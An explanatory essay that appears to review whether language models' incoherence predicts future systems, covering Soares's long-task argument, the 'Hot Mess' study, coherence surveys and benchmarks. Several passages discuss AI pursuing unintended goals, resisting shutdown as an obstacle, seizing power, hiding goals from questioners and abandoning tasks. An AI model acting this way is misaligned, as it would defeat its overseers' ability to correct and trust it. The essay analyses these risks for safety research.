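# Does the Incoherence of Today's Language Models Tell Us Anything About Future Systems?

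## The dispute and four kinds of incoherence

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write or, increasingly, take actions on a computer. Their behaviour is often inconsistent. A model may give opposite answers when asked the same question twice or lose track of a task halfway through, and few models show goals that last from one conversation to the next. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much we can infer from this about future systems.

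Pessimists think we can learn little about future systems from the incoherence of today's models. Hard, long tasks require steady pursuit of a goal, and both training and commercial demand push toward models that complete such tasks. Pessimists expect this push, which can be called task pressure, to make future models coherent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for instance, argues that a system able to finish long tasks will also behave as though it wants things. Optimists reply that models can keep becoming more capable by using context-bound heuristics, which are learned rules of action that particular situations trigger and that serve no single overall goal. If they are right, the incoherence may last. Some go further and claim that behaviour becomes less coherent as intelligence rises. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim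 on language models.

Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "coherence", which covers at least four properties. A model can have one of them and lack another.

### How developers train and run a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including texts by people with opposite aims. This stage does not reward the model for bringing about an outcome in the world.

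Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts a task many times, and a person, another model or an automatic test scores each attempt. The training program then changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Hägele and colleagues write that before reinforcement learning, a language model is not an optimiser (a system that steers toward some target), and that developers have to train it to act as one.

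Developers then often run the model as an agent. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) defines an agent as a system that uses external tools and works in a loop of environment, action and feedback. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the program executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. A rollout is one complete run on one task, from the prompt to the last action.

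The weights normally stay fixed during a rollout, but the context changes. The context is the text that the model can take into account, and its length is limited. In *YC-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a simulated startup for a year but can see only the last 20 turns of its history, so it must use a scratchpad to keep anything older. If the agent doesn't write down which clients are out to harm it, it will repeat the same costly mistake once the record of the first one is no longer in its context.

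The same weights produce many rollouts, which share no memory unless developers add it. So it matters whether a claim about coherence is about a single rollout or about the weights. For example, an agent may hold a goal for a week because the goal is written at the top of its context, and the next rollout may hold the opposite goal just as firmly.

This bears on inner alignment, the problem of whether training instils the goal that the developers intended. The usual worry is that a model learns a different goal, pursues it skilfully and perhaps seizes power as a step toward it. Hägele and colleagues point out that this scenario also requires the system to remain a coherent optimiser over a long horizon. A model with no stable goals can't have learned a stable wrong one. It can still do damage, but the damage would look more like an industrial accident than the result of a plan.

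### Four properties under one word

*Task persistence* means continuing to pursue an assigned goal through many steps and obstacles within one task. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a simulated online shop that a model had to run for 365 days, with two decision windows a day. In one run, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop could not recover. It then took no action in the shop in 355 of the remaining 523 windows, although it still had workable moves. On day 282 of another run, Qwen3.7-Max mistook day 285 for the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty places in its catalogue, with 83 days still to go. Backlund and Petersson (2025) had already found similar failures in *Vending-Bench*, where models operated a simulated vending machine. Every model had some runs that derailed through forgotten orders, misread delivery schedules or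 what they called "meltdown" loops.

Poor results alone do not show a lack of persistence. In the simpler of the two software set-ups that Shi and colleagues used, GPT-5.6 Sol used a tool in about 99% of its decision windows even in its least active 30-day stretch of the year. It still ended with less than a fifth of the average net assets of three human participants who had no e-commerce experience. An agent can also keep acting after its actions stop serving the goal, which Shi and colleagues treat as a separate failure from falling idle.

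*Cross-context goals* are goals that a model pursues across many different tasks and conversations, whatever the user asks for. A person who wants to be rich, for example, still wants that after changing employers. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to demonstrating that a model lacks such a goal. The researchers had models manage a simulated stock portfolio for 15 steps with instructions to maximise profit, then changed the instructions to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models in the test, all from 2025 or earlier, reliably switched to the new goal at once.

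That inference relies on a test built for another purpose. Menon and colleagues were measuring drift away from assigned goals, and a model could readily drop profit while still caring about something the simulation never touched. Failing to switch would not have proved the opposite either. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, and the researchers could not tell whether these models had missed the change or had followed the earlier context in spite of it. The old goal came from the same run, so its persistence is not evidence about goals that carry over between runs. Most developers would count the absence of cross-context goals as a success. It is "incoherence" only in the sense that no single purpose unites everything the model does.

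*Preference consistency* is how well a model's stated choices fit together. Consistent choices are transitive, so a model that picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. They should also stay the same when somebody rewords the question. Hägele and colleagues found a case where Claude Sonnet 4 didn't answer consistently even when the question stayed the same. They repeatedly asked it a two-option question about being disconnected, and its answer flipped between A and B on almost every sample. They chose this case because its variance was among the highest in their data, so it illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it is.

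The fourth property is the *consistency of errors* across repeated attempts. Its opposite is error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A. A model that answers C every time has an error-incoherence of zero on that question. If its wrong answers vary among B, C and D, its error-incoherence is higher. Hägele and colleagues also measured this on software repairs, running each model 30 times on every problem and recording which automatic tests its code passed. Error-incoherence was higher for OpenAI's o4-mini than for its o3-mini, at least on the problems that took few actions.

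This last property has caused the most confusion, because the first versions of the work called it "incoherence". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objected that readers would take the technical term in its everyday sense and draw conclusions about future systems that the measurements could not support. In a reply, the paper's side conceded much of this, proposed the name "cross-sample error-consistency", and listed other notions that the experiments had not studied, including how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single transcript resemble one another. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, defended the findings but agreed that the measure concerns the make-up of the errors, which is separate from how many errors there are and how consistent the successful runs are. The objection about wording seems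 right, and the two sides now nearly agree on it, but they still disagree about what the measurements imply for more powerful systems.

### One agent, four answers

An invented example helps distinguish the properties. A company asks an agent to move its software from an old database to a new one, a job that takes four days. The agent has to copy several million customer records, rewrite the parts of the software that read them, and switch to the new database without losing any orders.

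Suppose the agent does this well. On the second night a copying script crashes, and the agent finds the faulty record, repairs the script and resumes. On the third day the new database rejects some old date formats, so the agent writes a converter and checks its output against the original. The following week the company asks for everything to go back into the old database. In a new rollout, the agent reverses the whole move with equal care and makes no attempt to protect its earlier work. It shows strong task persistence in both jobs without bringing a goal of its own to either.

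Suppose the company now runs the original job ten times on identical test copies, and seven runs succeed while three fail. In one failed run, the agent cuts the leading zeros off postal codes. In another, it drops the orders placed on 29 February, and in the third, it forgets to turn the old system off. These errors have almost nothing in common, so error-incoherence is high, even though each run stayed on the job for four days. If all three runs had mangled the postal codes in the same way, error-incoherence would be low. A hidden goal would produce consistent errors, but so would ignorance, and the most likely explanation in this case would be a simple misconception about postal codes.

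The agent's preferences can also be incoherent without the other kinds of incoherence. Asked in general terms, it might rank speed above safety, safety above cost, and cost above speed. This circular ranking does no harm as long as the company's written requirements settle every trade-off that comes up during the migration. It would matter if the agent had to decide for itself how much downtime to accept to save money.

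Finally, an agent could slip a preference for one cloud provider into every job it gets, at every company, but lose its place in any task longer than a day. It would have a cross-context goal and poor persistence. Observers who looked only at its botched migrations would call it incoherent and might stop worrying too early, even though the provider would be gaining customers from the short jobs.

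### Relative and absolute coherence

In the discussion under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one commenter made a distinction that applies across these four properties. "Relative coherence" is how well a system's parts work together, compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. A system scores badly if its parts work against each other or if it could easily be improved. "Absolute coherence" is the ability to combine many things toward some end, such as many actions over a long time.

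Capability can increase while coherence decreases. The commenter thought it plausible that Google is less coherent today, in the relative sense, than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can obviously do far more. An infant with about five possible actions may direct them all quite efficiently at getting fed and getting to sleep, whereas an adult has many projects and misses opportunities in most of them. Learning can also make someone more capable but less integrated. A student who picks up some theorems superficially can solve the problems in the textbook but fails to connect the theorems with the rest of what they know.

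When optimists observe that intelligent things are often a mess, they usually mean that these things lack relative coherence, and the examples support them. The pessimists' argument mostly depends on absolute coherence, because an opponent's danger comes from how much it can bring to bear on a task, not how much it wastes. The commenter concluded that a good argument against relative coherence would do little to show that advanced AI is safe. Another participant thought the distinction valid but moot, because the AI industry explicitly wants the kind of intelligence that amounts to long-term coherence.

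That reply is stronger for some of the four properties than for others. Task persistence is close to absolute coherence, and it is what customers pay for. An agent that completes a four-day migration has directed thousands of actions toward one end. Circular preferences are a defect of relative coherence, and a company might never notice them. Cross-context goals fit neither heading well, because an agent can put great effort into each assigned task without having any purpose that links them. Error-incoherence describes only a system's failures, so a very capable system with rare and scattered failures would score high on it. Evidence that task pressure strengthens persistence therefore does not automatically apply to the other three properties.

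To judge the dispute, we first need to specify which kind of incoherence is at issue. We then need to test whether long tasks require coherence of that kind and whether heuristics could succeed without it. The next step is to set out what each side predicts about present models, because an observation that both sides expected gives no reason to move toward either. It is useful to read the experiments on each kind, and to combine their results into an estimate about future systems, only after these steps.

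## The argument that long tasks require coherent goals

In November 2023, Nate Soares published a blog post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He was replying to people who had noticed that language models showed few desires and asked when the theorists who had predicted goal-driven "agents" would change their minds. Soares pointed out that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects. He considered their lack of desires and their weakness at long tasks more or less the same fact, and argued that anyone who expects AI to succeed at long tasks should also expect it to want things.

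Soares uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside the system. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but it would be natural to talk about the goal of a blender that spat out the oranges inside it, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense because it can reach checkmate however its opponent moves. Soares treats wanting as a matter of degree and doesn't claim that it resembles human desire.

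He called the post vague and its point almost tautological. If we add a premise that he had supplied in an earlier discussion, the argument has four steps:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. Nobody can write a complete plan in advance, because the plan would need a branch for every possible surprise, and the number of branches explodes.
3. A process can therefore succeed reliably only if it returns to the same target after each obstacle.
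4. A process that keeps returning to the same target wants that target in the behaviourist sense.

Soares concludes that it would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise, if AI began to succeed at long tasks without wanting more.

Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target need not be the one developers trained or asked the system to reach. His example is human evolution. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends, and these wants led them to have many descendants. An alien observer might have concluded that they wanted to spread their genes. The invention of birth control showed that they had never been aiming at that. Soares expects an AI's targets to be a similar mix of things that happened to go along with success in training. He argues that programmers who later tried to shut the system down would be another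 obstacle to those targets, and that the system would by then be very good at overcoming obstacles.

A reader can accept the four steps and reject this addition. An agent that manages a four-day database migration must keep pursuing some goal, but that goal may simply be to complete the migration.

### Plans too large to write down

To illustrate the premise about planning, suppose a migration has 40 points, each with three possible outcomes. A complete plan would need 3^40 branches, or about 12 billion billion. An agent that responds to events as they happen has to deal with only the 40 outcomes that actually occur.

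Soares describes a reasoner as a way of compressing such a plan. An instruction to run an experiment and think about the result is short, yet it covers every possible result, as long as something that can think carries it out. Even with unlimited space, writing the full plan in advance would take too long. A surprising experiment may force a scientist to rethink the basic concepts of the field, and someone planning in advance would have to do that rethinking for every result that might occur, not just the one that does.

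This matters for a popular safety proposal to build an "oracle" that only answers questions and let people act on its answers. Soares thinks that asking an oracle for a plan to reach a difficult goal has four possible outcomes. The oracle may find no plan, or it may run out of time and memory, and either way it is useless. It may propose running a reasoner that responds to events, in which case people have to make that reasoner safe. Or it may ask for a stream of observations and return one action at a time, for reasons its operators can't follow, so they have to trust the oracle itself.

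A full plan for an open-ended task does seem too large to write out in advance. Even chess has too many continuations for a program to list its moves before the game. But the size of the plan doesn't determine where the target comes from at each step. A commenter asked why an operator couldn't just ask the system, at every step, which action would now do most to bring about X. The operator would never need the full plan, and the system might have no lasting interest in X. Soares can reply that the operator still depends on a reasoner that nobody fully understands, but we can't tell from the size of the plan whether that reasoner has aims of its own.

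### Obstacles and drift

A task can be long without producing surprises. Copying several million records takes a long time, but a simple script can do most of the work. Soares offered a long series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing as an example of a long task that is hard, but Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted that it was a good example. A writer can decide what will happen, note it down, and hint at it while writing the earlier chapters. None of these steps seems to require much wanting.

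Another commenter tried to turn the disagreement into a bet, giving a 70% chance that by December 2025, AI could write novels that matched or beat a random novel from an American bookstore in at least half of blind comparisons. If so, the commenter was 85% confident that a system about as "tool-like" as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could do it. Others objected that the dispute was almost entirely about what "tool-like" meant and that nobody knew how to measure it. Good AI novels would therefore not have settled the disagreement. The argument that long tasks require coherent goals applies to a task to the extent that the agent meets surprises while doing it, and the length of the task is only a rough guide to that.

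When a task does bring surprises, it is hard to deny that the agent has to keep its target. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, and at each step it has a probability *p* of drifting to another aim and never coming back. Its chance of staying on the task until the end is (1 − *p*)^1000. For this to reach 50%, *p* can be no higher than about 0.0007, or one step in 1,440. If the task is twice as long, *p* must be about half as large. An agent that notices its drift and returns can drift far more often and still complete the task. Soares emphasises this ability to reorient, which Kimi K2.6 lacked when it gave up on its simulated shop.

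There is also some statistical evidence. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that persistence, "dexterity" and adaptability underlie success on long tasks. The researchers built simple tests of these abilities and compared agents' scores with their results on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs. One test of adaptability, which drew on developmental psychology, correlated with SWE-bench at *r* = 0.95, meaning that a straight line through the adaptability scores accounts for about 90% of the variation in SWE-bench scores. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. The researchers call these results preliminary. Better models also tend to be better at most things, which would produce high correlations even if adaptability played no special part. And many software repairs are far smaller than the projects Soares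 had in mind.

The argument is weakest when it infers that a model has coherent goals because the process containing it stays on target. In a typical agent, the surrounding program supplies the goal and may prompt the model to plan, criticise its plan, act and review the result. A company can likewise carry out a ten-year strategy with employees who think mainly about this week's work. One of Soares's critics compared a language model in this arrangement to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the longer term. If engineers designed the part that acts as manager, they know how it works and can give it a different goal.

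### Tasks, minds and markets

Thane Ruthenis's version of the argument avoids this difficulty. He holds that the need for coherence comes from the task rather than from the mind performing it. A complicated task takes many actions, perhaps in several fields and over a long time, and whatever carries it out has to aim all of them at the same result. The more actions the task requires, the more the process will resemble an agent that has the task as its goal. This holds whether the process is a single model, a model with a surrounding program, or a department of people.

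Ruthenis was answering a sceptic who doubted that training for capability makes minds coherent. The sceptic accepted most of this version of the argument but pointed out how much it leaves out. A process that achieves an end must be coherent while it does so, but it doesn't follow that the minds taking part in such processes become more coherent as they improve. For language models, this is the difference between a rollout and the weights. Ruthenis's argument gives us reason to expect coherent rollouts, whereas many of the best-known fears are about weights that carry the same goal into every rollout.

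To close this gap, Ruthenis also argued that if only some of a mind's learned tendencies serve long-term goals, those tendencies will reshape the mind in their favour. They would try to control the short-sighted ones and bargain with one another. The sceptic replied that this holds only if a mind's present tendencies are the main influence on its future. Data and surroundings usually matter more, and they may reward short-term behaviour. Other people may also distrust anyone who pursues a long-term goal without restraint. This reply seems fair for current models, whose weights developers change from outside, but it would be less convincing for a system that could redesign itself.

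Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory", according to which more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. He reasoned that acting only in pursuit of a well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, and that it becomes harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. In a reply on LessWrong, a reader suggested replacing "intelligence" throughout the classic arguments about AI risk with "general competence", defined as intelligence multiplied by coherence. The reader thought the arguments would survive the change. An incoherent AI would struggle to take over the world, but it would also struggle to compete with more coherent systems in the marketplace, and perhaps even in training.

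The definition can be written as *G* = *I* × *C*. Nobody has units for any of the three quantities, so the equation is only a way of thinking about the problem. It still shows that Sohl-Dickstein's trend could be real without offering much protection. If intelligence rose sixfold while coherence fell by half, competence would still triple. Another commenter noted that people may well be less coherent than amoebas, but they kill huge numbers of them whenever they clean a sink.

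By the same arithmetic, however, selecting for competence doesn't guarantee that coherence will rise, because most of the improvement may come from intelligence. Long tasks limit how much intelligence can make up for incoherence. An agent that has a 1% chance of drifting at each step and never recovers will finish a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts, however cleverly it performs each step. Extra intelligence would help only if the agent used it to notice the drift, which would amount to becoming more persistent.

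Ruthenis observes that the AI industry is trying hard to produce systems with coherent long-term goals, and that companies are eager to do well on tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task models can complete. Models already complete much longer tasks than they did in 2023. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Soares's post, says that people who worry about AI are relieved that language models don't seem to try hard to achieve long-term goals on their own, while investors and engineers regret this and work to fix it. To the extent that the engineers succeed, the reason for relief disappears. Byrnes thinks the connection between these two reactions is the main insight of the post, although he says it is not new.

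### Two senses of wanting

Christiano objected mainly to the step from successful steering to "wanting". If a system is good at working out which action would do most to bring about X, and steers toward Y just as well when asked about Y instead, then it is retargetable, and its operators can choose what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk, however, usually assume that people cannot control what an AI wants and cannot test it reliably, because the AI will work against their tests. Christiano accused Soares of moving between two senses of "wanting", a weak one that long tasks require and a stronger one that an AI would need to have before it would undermine safety measures.

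He added that agents built on the language models of 2023 could already change their approach when they met an obstacle, so by Soares's definition they wanted things. This made it unclear what Soares meant when he agreed that AI showed little sign of wanting. The people Soares was answering meant instead that models didn't seem to have preferences about their own training objective, or any preferences that stayed the same over time.

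The agent that reversed its own database migration is an example of what Christiano means. It satisfies the behaviourist definition both when it migrates the database and when it reverses the migration, with opposite targets. Real models don't always switch goals this way. Some of those that Menon and colleagues tested kept pursuing their old goal after the researchers gave them a new one. Retargetability, like wanting, seems to come in degrees, and a system can lack it for ordinary reasons, such as missing a change in its instructions.

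A defender of Soares replied that a system that wants whatever its prompt specifies still wants something. The defender agreed that such a system would be very safe, but said the claim in the post's title is only that the ability to do long tasks goes together with wanting. The defender saw whether people will be able to see and control what future systems want as a separate question, to take up after settling the first. The defender put most hope in keeping a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, faithful to what drives its behaviour. If developers could maintain this up to human-level AI and beyond, the defender would be fairly optimistic, and thought Soares would be too.

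This answer defends the claim in the post's title but weakens the rest of the argument. Soares's warning about shutdown assumes that a system has a target its operators didn't choose and can't change. The four steps don't show that it would, so the warning depends on his separate claim that systems will pursue something other than what developers trained or asked for. He supports that claim mainly by comparison with evolution, and the comparison is imperfect. Early humans couldn't be told what evolution was selecting for, whereas developers can describe a goal to a language model in words, and the model can often explain it back. But even if a model understands an instruction, its training may not have made it follow that instruction when the stakes are high.

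Christiano also expects more powerful systems to want things in the behaviourist sense, but for a different reason. A system that gets high reward in a wide variety of situations is likely to want reward itself, or something that reliably goes with it. He thinks this tendency grows with general competence rather than with the ability to do long tasks in particular, so he regards every new model as some evidence about it.

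One of the critics argued that operators can easily redirect a language-model agent as long as most of its ability comes from imitating people and from the program engineers have built around it, but conceded that this might change if most of the ability came from large amounts of reinforcement learning instead. Developers have come to rely much more on reinforcement learning since 2023, so the concession matters more now than it did then.

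### Ways around the conclusion

The same critic suggested a training method that might produce success on long tasks without a long-term goal. Suppose developers want an AI to carry out a six-month project. A person reviews each hour of its work and scores its actions by how much they seem likely to help the project. The AI is rewarded based on these scores, regardless of the project's eventual outcome. At 40 hours a week, the project involves about 1,000 reviews. The AI might learn to want good scores for the next hour's work, while the human reviewer would keep the six-month goal in mind.

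This fits Ruthenis's version of the argument, because the process as a whole remains coherent and a person supplies the coherence. The drawback is that performance suffers, because reviewers will give low scores to strange but excellent moves they don't understand and high scores to work that merely looks promising. The critic acknowledged this but was unsure whether the loss would be large. Training on final outcomes is also very expensive, even for tasks of about two hours, because the training program has to wait until the end of each attempt to learn anything. The method might therefore survive in a competitive market, but only if reviewers' judgements were good enough.

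Byrnes thought that nothing in Soares's post proves that disaster is coming, and he listed three well-known ways it might be avoided. An AI could want to finish a long task and also want to be honest and helpful, as many people do. If it wanted to be honest and helpful strongly enough, it would put that first when the two conflicted. For this to work, the AI would have to care about honesty in all its tasks, whatever the prompt said. That would be a cross-context goal, though a welcome one, so having no such goals would not be the safest outcome.

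Developers might also shape what the system wants so that betrayal doesn't look attractive in situations unlike those in training. Byrnes connects this with rewarding the process of work instead of its results. He thinks the idea is sound in principle but is sceptical about putting it into practice.

Finally, people could decide not to build AI that pursues long-term goals on its own. They could keep humans in the loop and use AI mainly to answer questions. Byrnes recognises that economic pressure works against this. A participant in the discussion with Ruthenis pointed out that this restriction is also easy to undo. Anyone with access to a sufficiently good question-answerer can ask what it would do if it had a certain goal and certain tools, and then give it the tools.

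### Which kinds of incoherence the argument covers

The argument gives strong reason to expect agents to become more persistent at tasks, because an agent that keeps losing track of its goal will fail at difficult jobs where unexpected things happen. Customers also need agents that resist interference. For example, an agent that handles money must not empty the account because a stranger emails it instructions to do so.

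Customers don't need every ability that a dangerous agent might use, such as hiding a goal. A researcher who studies whether models can keep secrets guessed that if developers trained a model to deny knowing the result of the 2024 US election, a determined questioner could still get the answer out of it. The researcher saw no reason why smarter models should do much better. If that guess is right, a model could become very persistent and still be bad at hiding a goal from people who control everything it reads.

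The four steps provide little direct support for the claim that agents will have cross-context goals, since an agent can finish one job without carrying its goal into the next. A pessimist needs another premise, which could be Soares's claim about unintended targets or Christiano's suggestion that success in many different situations teaches a model to want reward.

The argument requires consistent preferences only where a conflict between them would interfere with the work. An agent that prefers design A to B, B to C, and C to A, and keeps switching between them, will never finish, so training on long tasks should discourage this. It is not obvious why the same training would make the model answer hypothetical questions consistently. The argument also predicts little about error-incoherence, which concerns only the failures that remain after training.

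A separate argument for consistent preferences, which doesn't depend on long tasks, is that an agent without them can be exploited. For example, an agent might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and be willing to pay a dollar to exchange any item for one it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay a dollar to get C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. It then has A again but three dollars less, and a trader can repeat the cycle until its money runs out. Philosophers call such an agent a money pump. Many people in AI safety have concluded that advanced agents will avoid exploitation by acting as if they were maximising a single measure of value. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that no theorem proves this, since money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions, one of which he thinks is probably false. He mainly disputes completeness,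 the requirement that an agent either prefer one of any two options or value them exactly equally. If an agent likes an improved version of A better than plain A but has no preference between B and either version, it might exchange improved A for B, then B for plain A, and end up worse off. It can prevent this, while keeping its preferences incomplete, by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The best reply is to claim only that agents tend to become more consistent, as Grace (2021) does in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An agent that loses money through inconsistent choices has a reason to correct them, and so do its developers. The strength of this reason depends on whether anyone can profit from the inconsistency. It is considerable for an agent that trades all day with strangers, and slight for the migration agent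 with its written requirements.

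## The argument that capability can grow on context-bound heuristics

Sohl-Dickstein published his essay on the hot mess theory in March 2023, when he was a research scientist at Google Brain. He was responding to the familiar story of a highly intelligent machine that seizes power in pursuit of the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that this machine, besides being intelligent, pursues one well-defined goal without wavering. He called this property *supercoherence*, meaning behaviour much more coherent than that of any person or institution, and claimed that most work on misaligned AI assumes it. Several readers rejected that description of the field, including one who was already planning for AI systems that would be about as messy as people, at least at first.

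Sohl-Dickstein doubted that supercoherence comes with intelligence. Humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, but they change their goals and sabotage their own plans. When the language models of 2023 behaved unexpectedly, they did something ill-conceived, and a small change in the wording of the prompt could make them do something else. They were almost never pursuing a clear goal of their own instead of following their instructions.

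Training with a fixed objective doesn't guarantee coherence either. A model trained to predict text goes on to perform tasks where that objective no longer applies. In reinforcement learning, the objective itself is often unstable, because training relies partly on attempts by earlier versions of the model and may involve several models that influence one another.

### A survey of sixty entities

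Sohl-Dickstein tested his theory by asking 14 acquaintances for their judgements. All had or were pursuing a PhD, and most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

Raters were told to judge intelligence only by what an entity was capable of, not by how effectively it used its capabilities. The question about coherence was worded in three ways. Raters had to consider how well they could explain the entity's behaviour as optimising a single fixed utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is), how well its behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and to what degree it was not a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

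Sohl-Dickstein sensibly withheld his hypothesis from the raters and shuffled the list for each of them. No rater ranked both properties, so none could adjust one ranking to fit a theory about the other.

When Sohl-Dickstein averaged the rankings, entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent, whether they were living creatures, institutions or machine learning models. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a critical summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the correlation as strong for creatures and models and moderate for institutions. Raters also judged models to be far less coherent than living creatures of the same intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this gap, since extra intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it to survive and reproduce.

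He called the survey a pilot experiment and its results suggestive. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. The averages were still precise enough to show the trend, but they are hard to interpret if the raters were answering different questions. The AI company Anthropic presents the 2026 experiments by Hägele and colleagues as a way to test the same hypothesis with measurements instead of survey data.

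### What the raters may have been ranking

A participant in the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argued that the three wordings mix at least two notions. The first two suggest having one specific, simple goal. A thermostat does well by this standard, while a person with several unrelated projects does badly, even if the projects don't interfere with each other. The third wording is about parts that work against each other, as in someone who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment without ever trying a different approach. A person can have complicated goals without being a mess in this second sense.

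Simple things may also look coherent because they do so little. A person who runs the heater on a cold day with the window open seems to be sabotaging themselves, but a thermostat that does the same looks fine because nobody expects it to close the window. Another reader imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when it is short of water, but people may still consider it more coherent than a rat because its behaviour is easier to describe. Sohl-Dickstein recognised a similar problem when he wrote that crows could be as coherent as sea anemones, but that people may understand fewer of a crow's actions.

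The result for institutions has a further weakness, which statisticians call collider bias. Suppose 400 organisations divide evenly into four groups: clever and well run, clever and badly run, dull and well run, and dull and badly run. Cleverness and good management are unrelated in this population. But if the dull, badly run organisations never become well known, a list of well-known organisations will contain 200 clever ones, half of them well run, and 100 dull ones, all of them well run, so cleverness will seem to go with bad management. The reader who raised this thought it was an obvious problem for the institutions but not for the animals and plants.

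The survey therefore gives little evidence about any of the four kinds of coherence. It does support the more modest claim that the behaviour of intelligent things is hard to sum up as the pursuit of one goal. Sohl-Dickstein proposed replacing the coherence rankings with something measurable. For an organisation, this could be the share of its money or staff time that goes to activities with no direct link to its mission. Even this would require judgement, for example about whether fundraising counts as such an activity.

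### Learning first and reflecting later

The sceptic who debated Ruthenis gave a reason that doesn't rely on a survey for expecting intelligent systems to remain messy. The sceptic used "coherent agent" to mean an agent that has no conflicting drives and always acts for the same purposes. In this report's terms, such an agent would have a unified set of cross-context goals and consistent preferences.

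According to this argument, people and language models both become able to act by acquiring a tangle of context-bound heuristics before they can reflect on it. Children spend years learning from others and being rewarded or corrected before they can ask why they want what they want. A language model likewise learns from a huge amount of text that people wrote, and then from reinforcement. Neither the learner nor anyone else can see clearly how the tangle works, and it isn't obvious what untangling it would mean, since there may be no single goal behind it.

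Becoming coherent would then require an agent to understand and change itself, whereas becoming capable mainly requires learning about the world. People who want to get more done try to earn money, befriend powerful people or take courses. Those who want to be more coherent may instead reflect on what they have really wanted, or try out very different ways of living.

Finally, every real system has limited computing power, so it has to trade off making itself more consistent against doing other work. An AI with a hundred times the computing power of today's systems would face the same trade-off, because the world would still be far too large for it to understand fully. The sceptic added that the search for complete inner consistency can take up a person's whole life and leave nothing else accomplished. If all this is right, there is no strong reason to expect that training for capability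 will also produce coherence.

One commenter thought this set the standard for coherence too high. In the commenter's view, being coherent mostly means avoiding actions that get you less of everything you want than some other action would. What you want can be complicated, and it can include enough leisure to avoid burning out. By this standard, most highly effective people act coherently most of the time, without psychedelics or a life of meditation.

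Self-knowledge can also make an agent more capable. Another commenter gave the example of a powerful person who lies in bed all day grieving over the state of the world. Getting up would serve this person's goals better, whatever they are. An AI that does research on language models may make a surprising discovery that undermines several of its earlier conclusions, and it will do better work if it identifies which ones.

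A capable agent may not remove all its inconsistencies. A participant in the debate about the 2026 paper suggested that an intelligent agent may leave some alone because it gains more by acting on its present goals than by fixing them. If so, we should expect agents to fix the conflicts that seriously hinder their goals and tolerate those that don't, much as the money-pump argument suggests.

The comparison with people also fails because people have to do the work of improving themselves, whereas developers can make a language model more consistent by rewarding it for staying on its task. The model doesn't have to understand itself for this to work.

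Another objection was that a mind made of tangled heuristics can already be very coherent for a while. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers by hand will pursue that one goal for perhaps 20 minutes. The commenter asked why a similar structure couldn't come to govern all of a mind's behaviour. The sceptic answered that it could, but that we would need some reason to expect this from training that doesn't aim at it. The example shows that a tangle of heuristics can support persistence within a task, but not that a mind will carry a goal from one task to the next, since most people are happy to forget the multiplication once it's done.

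### Computations that paid off in training

In *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), the forum writer DragonGod defined a strongly coherent system as one that approximately chooses whatever action has the highest expected value under a single, unchanging utility function. DragonGod argued that real intelligent systems instead carry out computations that correlated with good performance in the past on whatever objective they were selected for.

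Play and friendship probably helped the ancestors of today's mammals survive and reproduce, but mammals value them for their own sake. They don't calculate whether a particular game will increase their number of descendants. The difference between valuing play and valuing descendants shows up when circumstances change. Soares and DragonGod both used this kind of evidence from evolution to make predictions about AI, and both could be right. Soares predicted that AI will have targets its developers never chose, and DragonGod predicted that these targets will be numerous and tied to particular situations.

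A follow-up post, *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?*, draws on shard theory, an account of how learning produces values. In this theory, rewards create heuristics called shards, which activate more strongly in situations similar to those in which they earned reward. A model rewarded for caution when it edits a database and for bold ideas when it writes advertisements may acquire both tendencies, and they may never conflict. *AI agents have contextual utility functions* goes further and claims that a perfectly rational agent can want different things in different contexts. The post argues that such agents can emerge even when developers select for high performance.

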